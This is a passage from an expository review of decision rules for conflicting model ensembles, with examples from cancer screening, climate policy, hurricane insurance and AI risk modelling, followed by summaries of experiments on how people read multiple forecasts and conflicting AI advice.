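Maximin protects patients when one model is right and most others are wrong, but it also lets a single bad model determine the result. Suppose 99 models put the probability of cancer at 0.05 and a faulty one puts it at 0.90. The mean is less than 0.06, but if a missed cancer is assigned a loss of 2, a doctor who follows maximin still orders the test. With enough models, at least one will probably justify testing almost any patient.

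Maximin can also lead a planner to ignore evidence. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices between treatments when even unlimited data would leave some doubt about which is better. In this setting, a planner who follows maximin keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. The paper also proves that every decision rule in this setting passes the usual minimum test of a good rule, which is that no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Since the test doesn't rule anything out, planners have to choose a rule based on what they care about.

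Maximin also gives bad results when people apply it to linked decisions one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, based on work by Elga, with two bets on a coin that may be biased to any degree. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both wins 5 for certain. But each bet has a worst case of −10, so someone who follows maximin refuses both and gives up the sure gain. Someone who follows minimax regret accepts each bet, because the maximum regret is 15 for refusing and 10 for accepting. One remedy is to apply maximin to the two bets together. A hospital could likewise apply it to a whole testing policy instead of to each patient.

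Manski prefers minimax regret because an action with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whichever model is right. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) contrasts this with the "ultra-pessimism" of maximin, which ranks actions by their worst outcomes, regardless of whether anything better was achievable.

The rule's most developed use with ensembles is in climate policy. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed it so that planners could use conflicting climate models without weighting them. They compared six policies for cutting emissions, each of which would be best if a particular one of six climate models were correct. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022)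 added a disagreement about values, namely how much costs to future generations should count today. Economists express this as a discount rate, and a higher rate makes future costs count for less.

Seven possible discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, gave 42 combinations of model and rate. The researchers took the best policy for each combination, added the option of doing nothing, and calculated the regret of all 43 policies under every combination. The results favoured a low discount rate of 2%. For most of the settings they tried, the chosen policy kept warming since 1900–1910 below 2°C.

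Minimax regret doesn't require weighting the models, but the result still depends on which models the planner includes. If the hospital added a sixth model that gave cancer a probability of 0.99, the maximum regret of not testing would rise from 0.80 to 0.98 and the doctor would test. A doctor who averaged the models with equal weights would still not test, because the mean probability would rise only to 0.47.

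Adding an option can also change the doctor's choice, even if the doctor rejects the new option. Suppose the doctor could operate at once, with a loss of 2 if there is no cancer and 0 if there is. Under M4, operating has an expected loss of only 0.2, which raises the regret of not testing to 1.6. The maximum regret is still 0.9 for testing and is 1.8 for operating, so the doctor now orders the test.

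When a decision covers many patients, a planner can also divide them between the actions, as *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* allows in public health. If a missed cancer is assigned a loss of 2, testing about 47% of patients with predictions like these lowers the maximum regret from 0.80 to 0.42 per patient. The hospital would then learn from the tests which models were right. However, it would have to explain to patients why it tested only some of those with the same predictions.

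### Partial and implicit weights

A planner may have doubts about a model without wanting to exclude it. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each possible state of the world a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a planner can lower one without raising the others.

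In the scan example, each model's prediction can be treated as a possible state. The hospital might give M1, M2 and M3 a degree of 0.5 because they are old. If it multiplies each regret by the degree of the model it comes from, the regret of testing falls from 0.90 to 0.45, which is below the 0.80 for not testing, so the doctor tests.

Dominitz and Manski find that weighted versions of expected welfare and minimax regret always meet two sensible conditions. A state with zero membership has no influence, and raising a state's membership never shifts the choice away from the action that is best in that state. Weighted maximin often fails one of these conditions. For example, if all welfare values are positive, multiplying by a membership of zero gives a welfare of zero, so an excluded state becomes the worst case. They also allow for a state that nobody has described, with the planner setting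 limits on how good or bad its results could be. This is one way to prepare for a disease that is not among the models' classes.

If the models are presented without weights, readers may simply weight them implicitly. The doctor's choice implies some view of how far to trust M4 and M5, whose average probability of cancer is 0.85, relative to M1, M2 and M3, whose average is 0.05. If the loss from a missed cancer is 2, testing makes sense only if M4 and M5 together deserve more than 56% of the weight. If the loss is 5, they need only 19%. A display could show this break-even weight. With a loss of 5, the doctor would then only have to judge whether M4 and M5 deserve at least about a fifth of the weight, which is easier than choosing an exact figure and more open to discussion than an unstated hunch.

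### The confidence approach

All these rules treat the set of models as fixed. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg argue that the set should depend on the stakes, so that a decision-maker relies on a few good models for minor decisions and considers a wider set for important ones. They adapt a theory by the economist Brian Hill and illustrate it with hurricane insurance.

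Insurers buy forecasts from modelling firms, and one leading firm, Risk Management Solutions, averages 13 models. Some of these models rest on conflicting explanations of why the Atlantic had few hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s, which makes their average hard to interpret. One explanation is a natural cycle that may bring another lull. The other is that particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, cooled the sea, in which case the lull may not return and insurers should expect more hurricanes.

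Past storms are too rare to show reliably which models are best. The standard record contains about 300 storms, a third of them major hurricanes, and covers at most 120 usable years. But UK regulators require insurers to plan for losses expected only once in 200 years. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg accept that averages work well when uncertainty is small, data are plentiful and different ways of scoring the models give similar results. They argue that hurricane forecasting meets none of these conditions.

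In a simplified example, an insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. The insurer must hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs $5,000 a year, so the minimum price based on the average is $5,000 + $720 = $5,720. Some underwriters distrust the average and raise it by an arbitrary factor. Doubling the average would raise the minimum price to $6,440.

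The confidence approach replaces this guesswork with five steps:

1. Start with the best-scoring model, which puts the chance at 0.70%, and add the others in order of their scores. The range widens from 0.70% alone to 0.70–0.71%, and eventually to 0.61–0.92%.
2. Sort the ranges into levels of confidence. Here the ranges from one to four models have low confidence, those from five to eight have medium, and those from nine or ten have high.
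3. Rate the stakes from 0 to 1. The contract is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the rating is 0.75.
4. Decide how much confidence such stakes require. This insurer requires low confidence for stakes below 0.6, high for stakes above 0.9, and medium in between.
5. Take the narrowest range at the required level and apply a decision rule to it.

The narrowest range with medium confidence is 0.68–0.76%. The example uses maximin, so the insurer prepares for the highest probability in that range, and the minimum price is $5,760. If $s$ is the stakes, $D(s)$ the level of confidence they require, and $K_{D(s)}$ the models that supply the range for that level, the rule is

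$$\min_a \max_{i \in K_{D(s)}} C_i(a).$$

The same method would give a price of $5,700 at low stakes, where only the best model counts, and $5,910 at high stakes. The difference matters more for a larger business. If 20 such contracts shared the cost of the reserve, the minimum price of each would be $970 with the average, $1,010 with the confidence approach and $1,690 with the doubled average.

The approach can also use what scientists know about particular models. The insurer in the example first planned to count ranges from eight models as high confidence. But the eighth model was designed for another region, and the modellers didn't want a decision to depend on it, so the insurer raised the threshold to nine.

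Roussos, Bradley and Frigg call the doubled price baseless and not cost-effective. Their example can't show that $5,760 is closer to the right price than the doubled figure, because nobody knows the true chance of a hurricane. The insurer's boundaries of 0.6 and 0.9 are also judgment calls, much like the decision to double the average. But the boundaries have the advantage that the insurer sets them once, openly, and applies them to every contract, whereas managers who know little about the models choose the doubling factor case by case.

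Choosing where to start is a greater difficulty. If no model is clearly the best, the insurer can build the ranges around the mean, but duplicate models can shift that mean. For some climate ensembles, critics argue that even the full range of the models deserves only low confidence, because the models share so many weaknesses. If so, an important decision requires a wider range than the models supply, and the approach gives little guidance on how much wider.

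### Several risk models for advanced AI

Governments face a similar choice of models when they try to estimate the harm that advanced AI could do, such as the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to make these estimates. They were beginning to agree that the field should expect to need several risk models, and that having several is an advantage.

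One reason to use several models is that different questions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear near that threshold, while one choosing between safeguards needs a model that traces how each safeguard reduces harm. The other reason is uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions give similar estimates, and that when the estimates diverge, the differences show which assumptions matter most. They recommend an ensemble approach and list how to communicate disagreement between models as a research priority.

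They also suggest averaging the models, with more weight on those that predict better, as weather forecasters do. This is hard to reconcile with their point that nobody can check these models against outcomes, because the catastrophes the models describe haven't happened. Until the predictions can be checked, the weights would rest on opinion, and policymakers would learn more from seeing each estimate beside the assumption that makes it differ from the others.

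Jackson and colleagues point out that models can differ on the size of a risk and still support the same decision. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. That ranking would be enough to decide which safeguard to fund first, but not whether any of them is worth its cost or whether a system is too dangerous to release, because those last two decisions depend on the size of the risk.

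For decisions about release, even maximin may not be cautious enough. Many current risk models cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so workshop participants thought the models' estimates may in effect be lower bounds. The highest estimate in an ensemble of such models could still be well below the true risk.

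## How people read multiple forecasts

A chart can include every forecast and still mislead readers who focus on one line and ignore the rest. Several research groups have tested how people read such charts, mostly by paying members of the public to answer questions online. The results support showing more than the summary forecast, but they differ on what readers do with extreme forecasts, and few participants make forecast-based decisions for a living.

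### Ten forecasts, a summary, or both

In April 2021, Yang and colleagues asked 309 US adults to advise hypothetical friends on whether to send their unvaccinated child back to school. The friends' limit was 300 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people. Participants saw ten real forecasts, a summary forecast made from their medians, or both, with about a third in each group. They gave a 95% range for the following week's cases, then gave their advice. Those who had seen only one display then saw both and answered again.

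| | Full display first | Summary first | Both from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average width of range, first answer | 414 | 256 | 305 |
| Average width after seeing both | 296 | 403 | 305 |
| Advised school, first answer | 37.5% | 49.0% | 55.4% |
| Advised school after seeing both | 36.5% | 47.1% | 55.4% |

A test across all three groups found that their first advice differed significantly (p = 0.033, meaning that differences this large would arise about 3% of the time if the displays had no effect). The 11.5-point gap between the full display and the summary has a margin of error of about 13 points, so on its own it could be chance. The 18-point gap between the full display and both together is harder to attribute to chance.

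Most other differences in the first answers were not significant. The groups gave similar midpoints for their ranges and were about equally likely to expect more than 300 cases. A comparison of averages found that people with the full display gave wider ranges than people with the summary, but a comparison of ranks, which a few extreme answers can't sway, found no difference. Some participants probably gave very wide ranges because two of the ten forecasts were much higher than the rest. No forecast was unusually low, so the outliers could only make the outlook seem worse.

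Once everyone had seen both displays, the groups' ranges no longer differed significantly, and Yang and colleagues conclude that their judgments converged. But the averages suggest that the two groups roughly swapped places, since people who started with the full display narrowed their ranges and people who started with the summary widened theirs. Answers varied so much between people that the test could easily have missed a remaining difference of 100 cases.

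The groups' advice didn't converge. In each group that saw a second display, the number of people advising school fell by only one or two, and the final advice still differed significantly between groups (p = 0.025), although everyone now had the same information. People may stick to advice once they have given it. Or the groups may have differed in caution from the start, despite random assignment.

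The order of the forecasts on the page also affects readers' estimates. In April 2024, Yang and colleagues showed 316 people the same ten forecasts, relabelled as flu forecasts, and asked whether the friends should vaccinate their child. They listed the forecasts in random order, by the width of their ranges, or by best guess. Sorting by width, which made the outliers easier to notice, produced the widest estimates (an average width of 839, against 657 for random order and 712 for best guess) and the highest midpoints. The advice did not differ significantly, but more than nine in ten people in every group recommended the vaccine, which left little room for a difference. When the researchers added the summary, the differences in the estimates were no longer significant.

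### The case for showing both

Yang and colleagues recommend showing the full display and the summary together by default. If readers have to click to see the second display, as on the CDC's current page, they may never see it, or may have already made up their minds by the time they do.

The extra complexity seems to be only a small burden for readers. Participants rated the combined display about as helpful as either display alone, and were about as confident in reading it. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of weather forecasts by Greis and colleagues, in which people preferred to see individual and combined forecasts side by side, especially when planning something important such as a wedding. However, some participants in that study said they didn't need or want so much detail, and that study's displays were much simpler than ten ranges with a summary.

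This case has two weaknesses. The school question had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that seeing both the summary and the full display leads to better advice. Also, people who saw both from the start were more willing to send the child to school than either of the other two groups, so the summary did not simply moderate the effect of the full display. If that result is real, some readers may have taken the summary as the answer and the ten forecasts as background. A hospital that shows doctors all five predictions for a scan under a large "benign" should check whether the doctors still notice the two that indicate cancer.

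### How much weight the worst forecast gets

Sarma and colleagues tested how people weigh conflicting forecasts by giving them an imaginary budget for protecting alpacas in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night. Not sending them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so blankets were worth sending whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Participants made 18 decisions using one forecast each, then 12 using several. In the main experiment, 80 people saw a bundle of seven evenly spread cumulative curves, while 76 saw a p-box, the band between the outermost two.

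The researchers used the optimism-pessimism rule to describe each person's choices with one number, the weight on the best case. It is 0 for someone who considers only the worst forecast and about 0.5 for someone who averages. They expected bundles to encourage averaging and p-boxes to encourage caution, but the average weight was 0.23 with p-boxes and 0.26 with bundles, a difference well within the margin of error. People's accounts of how they chose differed more between the two displays than their choices did. With the bundle, 33 people said they had mainly used the average, the median or the bulk of the forecasts. With the p-box, 13 said they had used the average or median.

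Participants leaned towards the worse forecasts but were reluctant to spend money on blankets. On average they sent them only when the chance of freezing reached 31%, although blankets are worth buying at 20%. Suppose the forecasts of freezing run evenly from 10% to 50%. A participant who puts a weight of 0.25 on the best case and 0.75 on the worst treats the chance as 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%, and sends the blankets. One who averages the forecasts gets 30% and, with the same 31% threshold, sends nothing. Here pessimism about the forecasts happens to offset the reluctance to spend. Many participants didn't realise they were reluctant. At least 23 across the experiments said they were being careful for the alpacas' sake, and one described waiting for a 40% chance as the safe choice.

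A further experiment, with 142 people, used bundles of 20 forecasts, 19 of them close together and one far away. The average weight on the best case was 0.14 when the outlier was the warmest forecast, and so the best case itself, and 0.64 when the outlier was the coldest. Sarma and colleagues calculate that people who ignored the outlier and averaged the other 19 forecasts would have weights of 0.17 and 0.85, respectively. About 39% of those who saw the cold outlier had a weight above 0.8. Sarma and colleagues conclude that many participants probably discounted the outlier, even when it was the worst case.

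Those high weights are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. Someone who averaged all 20 forecasts would have a weight of about 0.81, because one forecast in 20 barely moves an average. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who ignored the cold outlier from people who gave it an equal share. The average weight of 0.64 implies that participants as a whole gave the outlier more than an equal share. If the other 19 forecasts were near-copies of one model, though, it would deserve still more, closer to half the weight.

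A p-box shows the forecasts as a band that looks the same wherever most of them lie, so readers can't be swayed by where they cluster. Sarma and colleagues suggest p-boxes for designers who want to prevent that influence. Their results come from a choice between two actions, and participants got no feedback on the decisions that involved several forecasts. Those decisions also didn't affect participants' pay, although the researchers let them believe they did.

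### Averaging by eye and picking a winner

The people who saw the cold outlier had a mean weight of 0.64, but they read the forecasts in very different ways. In this group, 31% had a weight below 0.5 and so leaned towards the worst case, while another 39% had a weight above 0.8.

*Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* reports two experiments, each with 500 people, who predicted imaginary events from two or four forecasts. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others picked a single forecast as the most likely and ignored the rest, which is not rational without a reason to favour one forecast. Some used incidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two curves cross or the small bars that mark the ends of an interval.

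For the two forecasts centred on 0 and 4, averaging by eye gives 2, and so does choosing the point where the curves cross. Yet each model gives only a 16% chance of an outcome between 1 and 3. Choosing one forecast gives 0 or 4, each of which is likely under one model and very unlikely under the other. If half the readers choose 0 and half choose 4, their mean answer is also 2, so a researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that people had averaged the forecasts.

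Averaging the forecasts suits someone who has to name one number and wants a small squared error. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an outcome of 4 needs to keep both forecasts in mind instead of averaging them or choosing one.

### Trust against accuracy

People often trust the displays that help them least. In November 2021, Padilla and colleagues showed 200 US residents 16 charts of COVID-19 deaths. Each chart had a single median forecast, a 95% interval, or between 2 and 15 separate forecasts. Participants rated their trust in each chart from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

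Trust rose with the number of forecasts and then levelled off. Readers trusted nine forecasts more than most smaller sets, but not detectably more than six, and going from 9 to 15 made no clear difference. Trust was higher still for the simplest charts, with the 95% interval scoring about 10 points above the median line, 20 above the chart with nine forecasts and 36 above the chart with two. Readers also trusted grey lines slightly more than coloured ones (49.8 against 45).

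Deaths then fell by 32%. People who saw the interval or the median line, the two most trusted charts, were the least likely to predict a fall, although those who saw two or four forecasts did about as badly. Far fewer people were unsure when they saw the interval or the median than when they saw two forecasts, but these simpler charts did not make their predictions more accurate.

An experiment with another 299 people repeated the main result but not the levelling-off. Padilla and colleagues chose forecasts that covered only about the same range as the 95% interval, so the lines lay closer together. Trust peaked at seven forecasts and tended to fall as more were added. When people were asked to count 15 such lines, fewer than four in ten got within one of the right number. Among other participants, who saw the same charts with an extreme forecast added, trust did level off, after seven forecasts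 when the extreme was a best case and after five when it was a worst case. The range of six to nine is therefore a rough guide for well-separated lines, and closely packed ones may need a lower limit.

Adding the worst-case forecast also made people less likely to predict the fall in deaths, while adding the best case made little difference. Both experiments tested predictions for the same two weeks, which limits what the whole comparison of accuracy can show. The best-case forecast showed a decline, and deaths declined. If deaths had risen by a third instead, the charts with a worst case might have looked the most accurate. Showing that one design generally leads to better predictions requires testing many weeks, including some in which deaths rise.

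The trust result is better supported, and a third experiment with 800 people suggests one reason for it. Padilla and colleagues showed everyone the same interval but labelled it 25%, 50%, 95% or 99%. Average trust was about 50 for the two lower labels and just under 70 for the two higher ones. People responded to the labels only crudely, trusting the 25% interval about as much as the 50% one, although an accurate 25% interval misses the outcome three times out of four and an accurate 50% interval misses it half the time.

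When explaining how they had judged trust, 14% of participants in the first two experiments said that more models made a chart more trustworthy, and 6% said the opposite. Others trusted the forecasts that matched what they already expected. One participant expected deaths to rise over the holidays and distrusted any chart that showed a fall. Designers who choose the most trusted display may therefore be choosing the one that conflicts least with what readers already believe.

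### Showing a selection

Showing readers a few well-chosen forecasts might serve them better than showing a summary or every forecast. *Striking a Balance* tested this with 695 people and real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from five different weeks, without naming the disease. Each participant saw one of seven chart designs and clicked on it to predict deaths four weeks ahead. The researchers measured error as the distance in pixels between the click and the actual outcome.

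People who saw eight selected forecasts, one from each cluster, missed by about 15 pixels less than people who saw every forecast, who missed by roughly 93. They were also 9 points less surprised, on a 100-point scale, when they learned the outcome. But the researchers added this design late and recruited its participants seven weeks after the others. These participants were 34 years old on average, compared with about 43 for the experiment as a whole, so differences between the participants may explain some of the results.

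The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, recruiting 389 people for four of the designs at the same time. The selection again reduced the error, this time by 10 pixels, with a 95% range for the improvement from almost nothing to 20 pixels (p = 0.049). The p-value fell to 0.032 when the researchers excluded people who had answered an attention check carelessly. The selection also clearly reduced surprise again, by 8.6 points. People with the selected forecasts had reported less effort and frustration in the first experiment but didn't in the second, which suggests that the late group really was different. The selection probably helps readers predict, though by an uncertain and perhaps small amount.

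The choice of weeks may also have favoured showing one forecast per cluster. In three of the five weeks the actual outcome contrasted with the forecasts, and in another it was an outlier. Showing one forecast per cluster gives a lone forecast as much space as a large group of similar ones, which helps readers when the large group is wrong. In the one week when most forecasts were close to the outcome, all the designs did well. The researchers pooled the five weeks and did not test each type of week separately, so nobody yet knows whether a selection would make predictions worse over a long run of ordinary weeks, when extreme forecasts are usually wrong.

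The evidence against showing only a summary is stronger. Participants also marked the range in which they expected the outcome to fall. Those who saw only the mean of the forecasts marked ranges little more than half as wide as those marked by people who saw every forecast, and their ranges contained the outcome much less often. People who saw a 95% interval marked ranges of about the usual width, but these also missed the outcome more often. Both groups were more surprised by the outcome than people who had seen every forecast. This benefit of the full display doesn't depend on which line readers believed.

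Participants' trust in a chart again did not match how well they performed with it. A design that drew the routes between clusters led them to mark ranges that contained the outcome more often, partly because the ranges were wider. But they rated this design less accurate and less trustworthy than the chart of all forecasts.

### Letting readers choose how many to see

In all the experiments above, researchers set the number of forecasts, but Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, let participants choose how many to see. The 192 participants played operators of an electric grid during high fire danger, who had to switch off a circuit if they thought the wind would exceed 50 miles per hour. In each of 34 rounds, they started with one wind forecast and could add up to 19 more, one click at a time. Switching off the circuit cost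 a small sum, and leaving it on in a high wind cost five times as much. Given these costs and the rewards for correct decisions, the best policy was to switch off the circuit when at least half of the 20 forecasts exceeded the limit and to leave it on when a quarter or fewer did.

When extra forecasts were free, people looked at about five or six before deciding. They looked at more when a quarter or half of the forecasts exceeded the limit, and at fewer when nearly all fell on the same side of it. Their decisions did not depend on whether the first forecast they saw was the highest, the lowest or the one closest to the mean.

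Some participants had to pay one cent for each extra forecast. They requested far fewer and often decided after seeing only the first. Those who saw the lowest forecast first switched off the circuit less often than those who saw the highest first. One more forecast would have shown either group the opposite extreme and could have improved their chances of earning 10 cents and avoiding a 25-cent penalty.

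Some participants almost never paid. In the group that saw the lowest forecast first, these people left the circuit on in 69% of the rounds with dangerous wind, compared with 34% for the rest of the group. Their average bonus was −15 cents, compared with 81 cents for the rest. Most people who saw the forecasts in a fixed order didn't notice it, and only 19 of the 144 described the order correctly.

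Matzen and colleagues note that five or six is close to the number of forecasts at which trust levelled off in the work by Padilla and colleagues. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since one study measured when people stopped clicking and the other measured how they rated a finished chart. The effect of the fee matters more for design, because clicks, menus and slow pages also take time or effort. If a website shows one forecast and hides the others behind a button, people may base their decision on the first one alone.

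The task was also easier than real forecasting in one respect. The actual wind always followed one of the 20 forecasts, and if a quarter of them exceeded the limit, the chance of a high wind was about a quarter. In a real ensemble, the share of forecasts above a limit can rarely be read so directly as a probability.

### Where the results conflict

Hurricane maps seem to have the opposite effect to the COVID-19 charts. Yang and colleagues expected individual forecasts to make people more cautious, and their first experiment mostly supported this. But in a study by Ruginski and colleagues, people who saw individual storm tracks expected less damage and saw less uncertainty than people who saw a cone summarising the tracks. Witt and Clegg found that people were less likely to evacuate when they saw animated tracks. Demeritt and colleagues found that flood experts who saw individual forecasts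 were more inclined to wait before issuing an evacuation order.

The way the forecasts are drawn may explain much of this. A wide cone looks like a large storm, and Ruginski and colleagues' participants predicted more damage when the cone was wider, apparently mistaking uncertainty for a stronger storm. Thin lines leave gaps, and a town in a gap can look safe even if the storm is as likely to go there as anywhere nearby. On the COVID-19 chart, every outlier was high, so the only extreme forecasts that could be added were alarming ones. The effect of individual forecasts on caution depends on whether the extreme ones point towards the danger or away from it, and on what the summary looks like.

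In three experiments with 303 novices for a University of Utah doctoral dissertation, Padilla found that both the design of a hurricane display and what viewers knew about it could change the errors they made. A short explanation next to a chart may therefore help, but it can't be relied on to make up for a misleading design.

The findings on outliers conflict as well. Two high forecasts out of ten seem to have widened people's ranges in the school experiment, while many of Sarma and colleagues' participants apparently discounted a single outlier among 20 forecasts. The outliers made up a larger share of the display in the school experiment, and each had its own bar instead of being one thin curve among many. The school experiment also asked for a range, which encourages people to look at the extremes, while Sarma and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, which encourages people to settle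 on one estimate.

Differences in trust between chart designs were large in the experiments by Padilla and colleagues but mostly small or absent in *Striking a Balance* and in the study by Yang and colleagues. Padilla and colleagues had each person rate 16 charts in a row, which makes the differences between charts obvious. In the other studies, each person rated one design, or one followed by a fuller version, and had little to compare it with. Most readers of a hospital screen or a public website also have little to compare it with, so the large differences probably overstate how much changing the design would affect their trust.

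It is unsettled how seeing many forecasts affects people's beliefs. Padilla and colleagues report that in their earlier work, charts of many COVID-19 forecasts changed people's sense of their own and others' risk more than summaries did. They also cite a study by Leffrang and Müller in which people who saw many forecasts were less willing to adjust their own estimates of hospital admissions towards what they were shown than people who saw a single line or an interval. Both findings could be true, because a chart of many forecasts may worry people more by including some alarming lines, while giving them no single number to move towards.

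### What lay readers reveal about professionals

Nearly all this evidence comes from members of the public who were paid a few dollars at most for a 10- or 20-minute online task. Matzen and colleagues caution that this may reveal little about the people who run electric grids. Operators know when they need more information, and a small fee is unlikely to stop them getting it. They can also plan years ahead to collect it, for example by installing more weather stations. Their mistakes can lead to deaths and property damage rather than the loss of 25 cents. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with a small group of operators.

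Professionals also know things about the forecasters that the experiments left out. Yang and colleagues printed the modelling teams' names without explaining them, and Sarma and colleagues told participants only that all the forecasters were reliable. A health official who reads the same forecasts every week learns which team's model reacts badly to reporting backlogs and which assumes that a new variant will spread. This knowledge helps the official decide which outliers to take seriously, whereas someone new to the chart can judge only by its shape.

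Experience may change how people treat outliers. Yang and colleagues cite research by Harries and colleagues on advice, which found that inexperienced people tend to follow the consensus but give extreme opinions more weight as they gain experience. If that applies to forecasts, doctors and officials would be less likely than online volunteers to discount a lone worst case, and might instead take too many outliers seriously.

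Some findings are more likely to carry over to experts. Padilla and colleagues cite research in which people misread confidence intervals regardless of their expertise, and experts also notice where lines cross or have a gap between them. A quarter of the participants in the school experiment said they had worked in health care, and their ranges were no wider or narrower than other people's. This is only weak evidence, because people who have worked in health care may not be used to reading epidemic forecasts.

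The evidence is thinnest for diagnoses, because all of these experiments used forecasts of a quantity, such as deaths, temperature or wind speed, and none asked people to choose among several classes. A doctor looking at the five predictions for the scan can't average "benign" and "cancer" by eye, so they may be more tempted to pick just one prediction than the people reading charts were. A hospital could test this by giving its own doctors past scans with known diagnoses, randomly varying whether they see the summary, all five predictions or both, and counting missed cancers and unnecessary tests.

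## How people use conflicting advice from several AI models

A doctor who sees conflicting diagnoses has to accept one of them or reject them all. Researchers who study such choices count two kinds of mistake, over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

If seeing models disagree makes people check the case more carefully, they should follow less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If it only lowers their trust, they should follow less advice, whether right or wrong. It could also let them pick whichever model supports what they already think.

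### A second opinion beside the first

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 online workers whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw one AI model's answers, which were right on 15 of the reviews. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answers, which agreed with the AI on 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

People who saw second opinions followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. In the group with the most agreement, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Across 20 reviews, that means about 0.6 fewer mistakes on the five that the AI got wrong and 0.9 more on the 15 that it got right. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. With effects of this size, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time.

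The agreement rates imply that the second opinions were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time in the three groups, so they were worse than chance in one group. Participants also had little chance to check the advice. Half of them finished within 176 seconds, although the reviews totalled almost 6,000 words. Second opinions slowed people slightly in the two groups with more disagreement. The experiment is better evidence of how people in a hurry use conflicting labels than of how a doctor would examine a scan.

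In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the same human answers came from another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference overall. But participants who saw a supposed second AI that usually agreed with the first were right less often than those who saw only one model. They rejected more of the correct advice and did not follow significantly less of the wrong advice.

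A third experiment, with 336 people, gave second opinions only on request, and most people never asked for one. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, 31 people asked at least once. They followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who had no second opinions to ask for, and they did not reject significantly more right answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask, and it did not hold when the second opinions often disagreed with the AI.

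### Three models or five

In a more recent experiment, reported in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five decision trees, each right on 35 of 50 cases. The participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They gave an answer, read each model's prediction and explanation in turn, and then answered again.

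People were more accurate with advice from three models than from one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three models and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, the number of models made no significant difference. Five models were not significantly better than one on any task, but each group had only about 30 people, so this doesn't show that five are worse than three.

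The dating result is less impressive when compared with the models' own accuracy. Anyone who had copied a single model throughout would have scored 70%, more than the median score of participants advised by three models.

The main value of the study is that it separates good changes of mind from bad ones. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of the three models, and gives the percentage of the time that people switched to the majority's answer:

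| | All three models agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Income, majority right | 90% | 46% |
| Income, majority wrong | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending, majority right | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending, majority wrong | 58% | 25% |
| Dating, majority right | 59% | 37% |
| Dating, majority wrong | 68% | 35% |

When a single model dissented, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about half as often, but they were also much less likely to correct their own mistakes. On reoffending and dating, dissent reduced how often people followed wrong advice somewhat more than how often they followed right advice, which hints that they did some checking of the advice. But the researchers did not assign agreement at random, and cases on which models agree probably differ from the rest in other ways.

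With advice from five models, people's accuracy improved on all three tasks when the models split four to one. When the models split three to two, as they do on the example scan, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. People whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct three-to-two majority only 22% to 31% of the time, and their confidence fell on two of the tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, though a near-even split is also a weaker reason to change one's mind.

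### Contradictory answers from a language model

People often get conflicting advice from a single language model by asking it the same question twice. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied this by having 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The passages were based on answers from ChatGPT. Some correctly named the United Kingdom, and others wrongly named Germany.

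When all the passages agreed, nearly everyone believed them. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and read only wrong passages, 18 (95%) switched to the wrong answer, and 36 of the 38 people (95%) who started with a wrong answer and read only right passages switched to the right one.

When three passages did not all agree, 11 of 16 readers (69%) switched from a right answer to the majority's wrong one, and 27 of 38 (71%) switched from a wrong answer to the majority's right one. Disagreement therefore reduced the influence of right and wrong advice almost equally, as lower trust would. People who saw contradictions also rated the AI as less capable.

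After adjusting for differences such as the share of passages that were right, Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that people scored higher on three factual questions about the passages when the passages were inconsistent. Without the adjustment, the scores were similar. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. People also did worse on the main question when the first passage they read was wrong.

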